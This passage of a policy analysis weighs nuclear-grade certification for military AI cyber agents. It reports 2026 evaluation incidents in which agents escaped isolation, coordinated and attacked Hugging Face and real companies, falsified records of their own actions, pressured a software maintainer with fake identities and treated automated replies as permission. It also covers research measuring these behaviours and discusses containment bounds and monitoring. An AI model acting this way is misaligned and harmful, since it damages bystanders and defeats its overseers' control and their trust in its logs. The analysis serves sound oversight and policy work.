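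Dave Aitel, a security specialist who once worked for the National Security Agency, criticized an early version of their argument in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016). He objected that grouping spying tools with attack tools confused the discussion of proliferation. The objection matters for a list of deployments because the access an agent needs to copy files from an enemy computer is often enough to delete them. Operators may permit an agent only to read files, but reviewers should look at what its account allows.

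The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions bans attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that some cyberattacks are hard to control once they begin, which raises doubts about whether they comply. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons.

### How US officials estimate effects and approve operations

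The US military uses a five-level method to estimate collateral damage from bombs. Planners first check whether civilians or civilian buildings are near the target. At each later level they look more closely at the weapon and how it is delivered, and at the last level they estimate casualties. The method depends on tables of measured weapon effects.

No public tables list the effects of cyber tools. Under the 2018 edition of the Pentagon's doctrine on cyberspace operations, planners should consider cascading effects, which pass from the target into other systems; compounding effects, which arise when several effects interact; and collateral effects on civilians. They judge these effects from intelligence about the target. Under the law of war manual, they generally don't have to count a brief, minor loss of civilian internet service.

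The estimates have legal consequences. Under federal law, the defense secretary must notify Congress's defense committees within 48 hours of certain cyber operations against countries with which US forces aren't in open hostilities. Triggers include a "medium or high" collateral effects estimate and actual effects at that level, so the law also covers operations whose effects were underestimated.

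The current thresholds for who must approve a cyber operation aren't public. A 2012 directive, which Edward Snowden leaked, required the president's approval for any operation reasonably likely to cause deaths, significant property damage or serious harm to the US economy. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified memorandum that reportedly let him delegate approval to the defense secretary, and the Biden administration reportedly revised that policy in 2022.

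Lawyers also review cyber capabilities before use, as the Air Force has formally required since 2011. All of these steps depend on officials knowing roughly what the tool will do. A team can test a fixed program on a copy of the target's equipment and give its commander an estimate of the program's effects that still applies the following week.

### What changes when an agent picks the method and the target

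*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions against them, within a state's authorization but without live human approval of each engagement.

Stuxnet operated without live control, but its designers had chosen its destructive action in advance. An agent with a goal such as "disable this radar network" works out its method as it goes, and two runs from the same starting point can differ. Reviewers can test the agent many times, but each test shows only one way it might act.

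Recent tests show how little of the attack method an AI agent's operators need to supply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models only an objective. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12, respectively.

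The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test shows that models can find routes the network's builders hadn't planned, and a reviewer listing an agent's affordances would be even less likely to foresee them. It doesn't show that an agent could take over a well-defended enemy network, because the test network was small and had no real users or human defenders, and because a set-up error let the models start further inside than AISI intended.

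### Agents that left their tests in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organizations during hacking exercises at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Some of the agents went beyond the exercise they had been given.

The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems, some of them accidentally impossible. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack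 on Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass the impossible problems. Hugging Face wasn't part of the exercise, and some agents acknowledged this in their written reasoning before they joined the attack. An estimate of collateral effects would have started from the exercise's own machines and missed Hugging Face.

About 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts contained short passages in which an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. Such falsification is a serious problem for any regime that relies on logs. Nuclear custody depends on records that the thing in custody can't alter, and a military would likewise need records that its agents can't alter.

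The investigation has limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They also relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 transcripts because there was so much material.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

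In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after it had identified the system as real in its reasoning. In another run, an internal research model compromised a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

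The remaining run is the clearest case of an unbounded effect. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, aimed at a company that didn't exist, on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The model hadn't known that the security company existed, so a reviewer who asked for its target list beforehand would not have learned that the company was at risk.

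The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure. This reading is reasonable for the fictional-target cases, though it is also the more comfortable one for the company.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in a test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The report covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

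In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Its security team noticed the activity through general network monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

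In another case, Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

### Measuring the behavior in simulation

These incidents show that the behavior can happen, but not how often. To measure its frequency, AISI simulated the situation with no real systems within reach. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 scenarios in which the models faced a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and an internet connection appeared to be open by accident. A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that other people will install.

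GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could finish, so the true rates may be higher.

The researchers then took the ten scenarios that most often produced the behavior and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The share of runs with an attack fell from 52 percent (26 of 50) to 8 percent (4 of 49). At that rate, a unit that ran the agent ten times in similar situations would still have a better than even chance of at least one attack on a bystander, if the runs were independent.

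In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. The only reply available was an automated message telling it to use its best judgment, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. A military rule that an agent must ask before leaving its target list would therefore depend on a person being there to answer.

In November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. The researchers recreated the moment before the attack on the public project and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked directly,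 that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. These results came from a simulation, and a real order would normally reach an agent through its instructions instead of its notes.

OpenAI's own tests ranked Astra as safer than Sol, the reverse of AISI's ranking. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

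Caution is warranted because a test that finds no failures in *n* independent runs shows only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence. After a thousand runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. Demonstrating the nuclear limit of one in a billion this way would take about three billion such runs, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

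### What the test conditions say about military use

The testers had turned off the filters that AI companies use to block hacking with their public products. The results are therefore a poor guide to most of the agents on the office's list. A parts agent on GenAI.mil, for example, presumably runs with the vendor's filters on, and nobody has given it a hacking task.

An offensive cyber unit would probably use a model with relaxed filters, because filters that block hacking would block its mission. The tests are therefore closer to its situation than to a paying customer's. The unit would also give its agents difficult problems on networks with outside connections, the conditions that preceded the unsanctioned attacks.

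The tests differ from military operations in other ways. Several of the exercises were impossible or wrongly set up, which probably pushed agents towards unusual methods. AISI meant its scenarios to bring out the behavior, so 29 percent isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work. A military unit could also have staff watch an operation as it ran, though watching 1,200 agents at once would be difficult.

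The hardest condition to interpret is simulation awareness, in which a model notices signs of a test and may act differently because of them. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether its surroundings were real, and it may have carried out some of its attacks because it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation. That would make the measured rates too high. But Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that real people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In combat, an agent could mistake a real hospital's network for part of an exercise.

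The tests give the office good reason to doubt that instructions alone will keep an agent on its target list. But none of them involved a military's own model, orders or rules of engagement, so they don't provide a failure rate that the office can enter in a risk matrix.

### Strictest tier or built-in bounds

One argument for the strictest tier is that an agent's tier depends on the worst result it could cause, and nobody can state that result for an agent that can choose its own methods and targets over an open connection. Plausible candidates include an attack like NotPetya that spreads through hospitals or the military's own supply network. On this view, the agent stays in the top tier until its owner can show a limit on the harm it could cause. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* supports the concern with a severity chart in which self-replicating weapons score worst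 for healthcare and supply chains, although its scores are only illustrative.

However, no known cyberattack has caused harm on the scale of a nuclear detonation. NotPetya's losses were mostly financial, and the agents of 2026 did limited damage. If being unable to state a tool's maximum harm were enough to put it in the top tier, that tier would also include many ordinary hacking tools that people have used for decades with limited effects.

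The opposing view is that surety can't fit a cyber agent at any tier. Nuclear certification assumes that an item stays in custody and that its design doesn't change between reviews. A cyber tool can be stolen, as the National Security Agency's were, and using it may give the target a copy. An agent's design is also partly settled while it runs, so a certificate would cover the model and some settings but not the plans the agent makes later, which are the dangerous part. Supporters of this view would focus on building limits into the tool.

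| Bound | What it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target check before any damaging action | Harm to machines off the approved list | The intelligence is wrong, or an unlisted system depends on the target |
| Expiry date | Late effects and forgotten copies | A captured copy with the date removed |
| No self-spread | The number of machines reached | Moving between machines is part of the agent's task, and it finds another way to do so |
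| A gateway that blocks traffic to unapproved addresses | Everything the agent does from the operator's side | A second route, through a set-up error or a flaw that the agent finds |

Stuxnet had a target check and an expiry date, both in code that its designers fixed beforehand. The simulated attacks indicate that an agent's target check and expiry need to run in separate software that the agent can't change, because sentences in its instructions reduced the attacks without ending them. Running them separately would make the check and the expiry positive measures in the sense used in nuclear surety.

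The weakness of this view is that people build the bounds, and the people who ran these tests got them wrong. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, and Anthropic's test machines had an internet connection that nobody at the company knew about. A router fault gave the models unintended access even in December's Zero Energy test, after AISI had spent months tightening its controls. All three organizations had strong technical staff and good reasons to be careful.

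This failure record is a reason to have the bounds independently inspected, and so a reason to consider certification. An outside team can check a gateway, a target list and a shutdown switch, which are ordinary software that changes slowly and has an owner, even though it can't certify the plans a model might make. The Air Force already does something similar when it separates nuclear-critical software from the rest of a system and freezes only the critical part.

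The arrangement works only while the agent acts through a gateway that its operator controls. Some targets, like Natanz, have no internet connection, so the tool has to travel and act alone. A commander can't recall such an agent or see what it is doing, and any bounds on it have to run on machines the enemy owns. For those missions, a fixed program with a target check is less adaptable than an agent but much easier to assess. Nobody has published a way to bound such an agent, and a strict review would probably refuse to certify one.

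### Agents that defend networks

Defensive agents work on their own side's machines, which makes custody much simpler. The Army's planned Cyber Protection Team of agents, for example, would work on networks whose owners can list the computers on them. But a defensive agent often needs permission to change settings, delete files and disconnect machines across a whole network, and it can cause an outage without any enemy action.

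Self-spreading programs have caused harm even when they were meant to help. In August 2003, the Welchia worm tried to remove another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and install the missing security patch. It generated so much traffic that it clogged the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), a design for military agents that hunt enemy malware, distinguishes its agent from such "good viruses". The agent would copy itself only under explicit conditions and only to authorized, cooperating machines. The paper also argues for accepting some risk, because commanders must weigh an agent's faults against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if they had none. That argument is stronger now that an AI model can take over a simulated company network in less than a day.

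Software that stays on authorized machines can still have large effects. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024 went only to computers whose owners had installed its product, but it crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed treatment. No AI agent or attacker was involved.

Officials can usually state the most harm a defensive agent could do, because it can't directly change more machines than its account can reach, but that number may be very large. Suppose an agent protects a command's 4,000 computers and may disconnect any that look infected. An enemy who learns what makes a computer look infected to the agent could trick it into disconnecting the whole command just before an attack. If separate software lets the agent disconnect at most 50 machines an hour without a person's approval, and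 never the few that carry orders, the same trick would disconnect only 50 machines in the first hour. The limit would also slow the agent during a real infection, so the command would need someone on duty who can lift it.

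## The cost of nuclear-grade certification and its effect on adoption

Even a modest safeguard has a running cost. For example, the 50-machine limit on a defensive agent requires someone who can lift it to be on duty at all times. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person can cover perhaps 35. A two-person rule like the one for nuclear weapons would take about ten, and the command presumably adopted the agent to save labor.

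The full set of nuclear measures costs far more. It also brings an adoption penalty, meaning that slow or costly approval prevents or delays some use of agents and drives other use outside the rules. An office that puts too many agents in the top tier could end up with less control if staff do the same work with unreviewed tools.

### Where the money and time go

The F-35A fighter is a recent example of how long nuclear certification can take. The Air Force declared the aircraft ready for combat in August 2016, but the aircraft wasn't certified to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb until 12 October 2023. A program spokesman described more than ten years of work by 16 government and industry organizations. Some of that work, such as flight tests, would have been necessary for any new bomb, so certification doesn't account for the whole decade.

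Squadrons flew the F-35A with conventional weapons during those seven years, so the strict process delayed only one of the aircraft's missions. The office could treat agents the same way, letting one draft maintenance schedules for a weapon network while reviewers decide whether it may also install patches there.

Independent analysis is expensive mainly because it takes skilled people who don't work for the developer. In May 2025, Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Pentagon expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The Energy Department's research on better surety features cost roughly $40 million to $50 million a year in the late 2010s. These figures give a sense of scale, though neither is the price of a certificate.

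The cost of analysis also grows with the number of items. Suppose, hypothetically, that examining one agent takes five engineers a year, at $300,000 each. Ten agents would cost $15 million, which the Pentagon could easily afford. Examining the Pentagon's reported 100,000 agents in a year would cost $150 billion and require half a million engineers. Reviewers would have to work hundreds of times faster to make that realistic.

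Screening requires people to meet a standard and keep meeting it. In the mid-1970s, the Pentagon's reliability program for nuclear work covered about 120,000 people, and commanders removed around 5,000 of them a year for reasons such as drug or alcohol abuse. The program is much smaller now. For an AI agent, the equivalent group would be everyone who can change its model, tools, instructions or permissions, including some of the vendor's staff.

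The Pentagon pays for screening and inspections mostly out of ordinary unit and personnel budgets, which makes their total cost hard to separate from the overall cost of nuclear forces. They also take up people's attention. Larry Welch, who had led the 2008 review of the Air Force's nuclear mission, led another outside review in 2014 with John Harvey, a retired admiral. They found that inspections and reliability screening had become burdensome enough to interfere with the mission they were supposed to protect.

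Freezing a design reduces the need for reviews, but the equipment becomes outdated. Until 2019 the Air Force ran one of its nuclear command systems on 1970s computers that read eight-inch floppy disks, though tight budgets were probably as much to blame as certification. When the rules require special equipment, the military also has to keep buying it. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel disclosed that crews at three missile bases had only one set of tools for attaching warheads to 450 missiles and had been sending it to one another by commercial courier.

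Waiting for certification can do harm even when it adds no direct expense. The 101st Airborne's cyber agent reportedly saves 85 hours each time its workflow runs. If a unit runs that workflow every week, a nine-month wait for a certificate loses about 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's work. Delaying a counter-drone system could lead to a damaged aircraft or a dead soldier.

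### The Orange Book and the market for proof

The Pentagon has tried strict software certification before. In 1983 it published criteria for judging secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book after the color of its cover, with seven classes from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. An A1 system had the same security features as a B3 system, the next class down, but its developers also had to write a formal specification of the design and prove that it obeyed a mathematical model of the security policy.

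Only a handful of products reached A1, starting with Honeywell's SCOMP in the mid-1980s. Most of the demand was for much lower classes, partly because a 1987 government policy required agencies to bring shared systems up to class C2 by 1992, while buyers had no deadline for A1.

In 1981, engineers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation started work on a security kernel for its VAX machines, a small program that would let one computer run several operating systems at different levels of secrecy without leaks between them. They designed it to earn an A1 rating and got it working well enough for customers to test, but the company canceled it in 1990, before the evaluation was complete. Engineers on the project later blamed weak demand above all. The kernel arrived late and lacked features that ordinary buyers expected, such as Ethernet support, and export controls shrank the market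 further.

Buyers asked for high assurance in principle but wouldn't give up features or time to get it. The nuclear regime doesn't face this problem, because a unit can't choose an uncertified bomb. If the office creates a voluntary top tier, few agent owners will pay for it.

Later work made proof cheaper. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, and they estimated that designing and proving a similar kernel would take about eight. They cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, the international scheme that succeeded the Orange Book. At that rate, seL4 would have cost $87 million. They later put their own cost at about $360 a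 line.

The same team found that one new feature changed less than 5 percent of the kernel but required about 17 percent as much proof effort as the original kernel, because the new code affected properties that the team had proved elsewhere. This is the best available evidence that recertifying after a small change can take much more work than the size of the change suggests.

These prices apply to the ordinary software around an AI model, not to the model's weights, which have no specification to prove them against. Verifying a 3,000-line gateway that filters an agent's commands would cost about $1 million at the seL4 rate or $30 million at the industry rate. The office could afford that for a gateway that many agents share.

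### Low-risk parts in nuclear power plants

Civil nuclear power began with strict rules for a wide class of parts, and efforts to loosen them came later. American regulators require "special treatment" for a reactor's safety-related parts, which means quality assurance, testing and paperwork beyond normal industrial practice. A part was traditionally classed as safety-related because of its role in a set of accidents designers had to plan for, regardless of how much it contributed to the plant's overall risk.

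In 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that lets a plant sort its parts again by risk:

| | Significant for safety | Low significance for safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related under the old label** | Full special treatment stays | Most special treatment goes, but the plant needs reasonable confidence that the part will work |
| **Not safety-related under the old label** | The plant must check that its treatment of the part is good enough | Ordinary industrial practice |

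The South Texas Project, a nuclear plant that received an early exemption in 2001, ranked about three-quarters of the safety-related parts it reviewed as having low significance. Its staff had been giving nuclear-grade care to many parts that hardly affected the risk of an accident. Sorting by risk can also reveal parts that need more care than their old label required, so the rule includes a category for them.

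Even so, plants were slow to use the 2004 rule. The first to win approval was Vogtle, in Georgia, in December 2014. To qualify, a plant needs a detailed model of everything that could lead to an accident, outside experts to check the model, a panel to sort the parts, and regular reviews afterwards, so plants had to spend a good deal before they could expect to save money. Many more applied once others had shown that the process worked.

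The strict class had become too wide, and removing items from it took more than a decade and expensive analysis. The office would do better to define the class narrowly from the start. Where it can't, it could apply the strict rules by component, covering the part of a deployment that sends commands but not the part that formats reports. Agents are harder to classify than pumps, because engineers have decades of failure records for pumps.

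### Certificates and model turnover

A certificate for a bomb can stay useful for decades because the bomb hardly changes, but the Pentagon wants to replace its AI models often. In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered its digital and AI office to arrange for vendors' newest models to be in service within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

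A certification process like the F-35A's could not meet that deadline. Suppose certification takes nine months and a vendor releases a better model every four. If reviewers certify each release and units keep the old model until the new one is certified, the model in use will always be between nine and 13 months old, and reviewers will always have two or three certifications under way. If units instead switch on release, as the strategy intends, they will replace each model before its certification is finished.

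A certificate expires early only if the owner replaces the certified model with a newer one, and for some deployments little is lost by keeping the older model. An agent that checks launcher patches against a fixed list may gain little from a better model, while an agent that defends a network against attackers who use the newest models could lose a lot without one.

Freezing a model also requires a vendor that won't alter or withdraw it. The White House's June memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), emphasizes speed, but it also helps here. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump was probably most concerned about vendors cutting off the military, but certifiers need the same guarantee because they can't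 certify a model that a company might change overnight.

The Orange Book's evaluators faced a similar turnover problem, because companies often had a newer version on sale by the time an evaluation ended. In 1989 they introduced a ratings maintenance program that let a vendor's own trained staff extend a product's rating to an updated version by documenting each change. At first the program covered only the lower classes, so changes to products in the strictest classes still had to go back to the evaluators.

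An agent's owner could avoid much of this by certifying everything except the model. If a gateway, a fixed list of permissions and tamper-proof logs prevent the forbidden outcome whatever the model does, a new model doesn't invalidate the certificate. This would work for the patching agent if a separate team signs every patch, but not for the agent that marks vehicles for a strike, because the danger there is bad advice, which a gateway can't detect. That agent needs new tests for each new model, and the office's best hope is to make those tests fast.

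NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security, including ways to sustain "high-security AI systems". The order calls for publishing the methods only "where appropriate", so they may stay inside the government. Even then, they would let one unit reuse another's results.

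### How the Pentagon treats approval delays

The office would be asking for strict certification in a department whose leaders describe approvals as an obstacle. The January strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, along with authorities to operate. It also sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" in a speech introducing the strategy, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

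Project leaders also have an incentive to avoid certification. Each of the seven pace-setting projects, including Agent Network, must report measures of deployment speed every month, and the digital and AI office ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. A project leader who volunteers for a nine-month review will fall in the ranking.

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the strategy, objects that the strategy turns governance from a baseline into a negotiable exception, which is a fair description of the board's power. Most of the nuclear surety regime rests on department instructions, so a similar regime for agents would probably also start as an instruction, which the board could waive. If the office wants a top tier that lasts, it needs either an explicit exemption from the board's authority or an act of Congress.

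NSPM-11 is more balanced. It directs agencies to make frontier models available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers, but one of its four pillars is assurance, which calls for rigorous testing. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress funds one. The memorandum doesn't set a level of approval for any kind of agent, so the office can cite it to support either requiring strict certification or skipping it.

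The counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September goes furthest in treating delay as a danger. According to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, approval authorities must count delay as an operational risk, and every approval barrier must have a named owner, a timeline and a route for appeals. Anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to the joint counter-drone task force. After 30 days without an answer, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days.

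The memo also orders a single process to shorten security approvals for tested systems "from months to days or weeks", according to the summary in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Vincent reports that the corrected version, dated 5 November, tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

These rules cover only counter-drone equipment, and the release says they don't allow anyone to compromise the safety of the public or service members. They still shift the burden of proof, because a reviewer who refuses must sign an explanation that senior officials may read. Approval is therefore probably the easier choice in a doubtful case. Other parts of the memo would improve any certification regime. According to ExecutiveGov, a service must use another service's existing approvals and test results when commanders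 face the same threat, which would save money on agents too. A named owner and a timeline for each step would also have helped the Orange Book's customers.

The department doesn't have enough people to do the reviewing. GAO's October review, *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. The division that supports responsible use had filled three of its ten posts, which left one person for every 126 uses. Those three write guidance and training and don't certify anything, so a certification regime would have to add more staff than the ratio suggests.

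Six of the ten officials in the GAO's survey had identified risks in using their project in operations, according to KJZZ. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most of the ten had at least begun to set up oversight. Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common either finding is among the other projects.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. The working council where the department's components share problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its organizers had other priorities. Four components told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. The department accepted the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing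 and give the council a charter, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

If the Pentagon can't fill seven posts for guidance, it is unlikely to staff independent teams for hundreds of agents, though it might for five or ten. This shortage is a stronger practical argument for a small top tier than cost is, because Congress can provide money faster than the department can find people with the security clearance and the skill.

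### How people get around strict approval

Opponents of strict certification predict that people will evade it. Evidence exists for each kind of evasion they predict, but little of it involves AI agents and none involves surety-grade rules for such agents.

Pentagon employees have already used unapproved AI. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that some had connected work computers to the servers of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for at least two days before the department blocked access. The department's own generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, didn't open until that December. Nobody has shown that slow approvals drove those employees to DeepSeek, and curiosity about a famous new chatbot may explain most of it. The claim that a strict certification tier would push targeting staff to unapproved tools is conjecture, and it is less plausible for them than for office workers because the data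 they need sits on classified networks.

The nuclear force itself offers a better-documented case of people breaking strict rules under pressure. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly knowledge tests. The pass mark was 90 percent, and by most accounts the officers knew their jobs well enough. They cheated because commanders treated any score below 100 as a failure and based careers on it.

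The department can legally grant waivers in several ways, including through the Barrier Removal Board and, for vendors, under NSPM-11. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House in writing within 30 days. That design would suit a top tier for agents, because a signature leaves a record of each waiver and an end date keeps the waiver from amounting to a lower standard.

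Federal rules forbid agencies to split a purchase to stay under the threshold for simpler procedures, but auditors still find cases. A unit could easily avoid certification in the same way, by dividing a targeting agent into one that reads sensor data, one that ranks vehicles and one that drafts the recommendation, then registering three harmless-looking deployments. This danger is conjecture, and the office can guard against it by assigning the three agents a single tier.

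Some splitting is good engineering, though, such as keeping unmarked secrets away from the agent that writes summaries. The office should penalize a split only if it hides a path to harm in the paperwork without blocking it.

People also shape designs so that reviewers will assign them a less demanding certification grade. Boeing wanted to avoid a simulator training requirement for pilots of its 737 MAX airliner, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators imposed one. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. Congressional investigators found records from 2013 in which Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new could bring more certification and training work. A military program manager under pressure to report fast deployment would have a similar incentive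 to avoid a higher grade.

Two earlier losses of vendors had different causes. Digital Equipment left the market for A1 systems because too few customers wanted one, so strict certification contributed to the loss. Anthropic lost its classified work over contract terms, and the January strategy makes such disputes more likely by requiring contracts to allow "any lawful use". A surety requirement might also drive vendors away, since independent reviewers would want access to models and training records that companies guard closely. That is a guess, and a large enough contract could persuade vendors to accept the reviews.

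### The cost of fielding too early

Supporters of strict review reply that moving quickly also hurts adoption. A tool that fails in front of its users loses their trust, and commanders may then withdraw it or leave it switched off.

Boeing's experience shows how much underrating a hazard can cost. MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing had rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion. An office that relies on a commander to catch a strike agent's mistakes within seconds would be making a similar assumption.

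Microsoft developed a headset called IVAS for the Army to show soldiers maps and sensor images in front of their eyes. Soldiers who tested it complained of headaches, eyestrain and nausea. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.9 billion if it bought the headsets without establishing that soldiers would use them. The Army had to spend more time on a redesign.

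AI tools have had milder setbacks. In April 2025, concerns about data security led the Army to block its staff from NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that the Air Force had built and opened to other services. Soldiers who regularly used it for work had to find an alternative.

The department's theory of responsible AI, set out in its 2022 plan, relies on the argument that trustworthy systems overcome hesitation and so speed up adoption. The GAO repeats this argument. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. The theory is reasonable, but the GAO's text includes no measurement of how much faster people adopt a tool after responsible AI reviews.

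GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and it recommended requiring mature technologies to speed delivery. Programs that start before the technology works tend to lose the time later. But unlike a ship or a missile, an agent can be changed in an afternoon, so fielding it early on a low-stakes task can be an inexpensive way to find faults.

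These cases support testing before people depend on a system, but they don't show that nuclear-grade certification would have been worth its price. Headset trials with a few hundred soldiers revealed the IVAS problems, and a second sensor and an accurate hazard rating would probably have prevented the MAX crashes. Most agents need that kind of review, which takes days or weeks. The argument for going further depends on deployments where a first failure could be so large that nobody could withdraw the system and try again.

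## Where to set the threshold for the strictest tier

The case for a small top tier, limited to deployments whose first failure could be beyond recovery, has four steps:

1. Surety-grade certification costs a great deal, and few people can carry it out.
2. Most errors by military agents are recoverable.
3. A few possible errors are not.
4. The Pentagon should therefore reserve surety-grade certification for the deployments that could make those few errors.

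### Objections to the four steps

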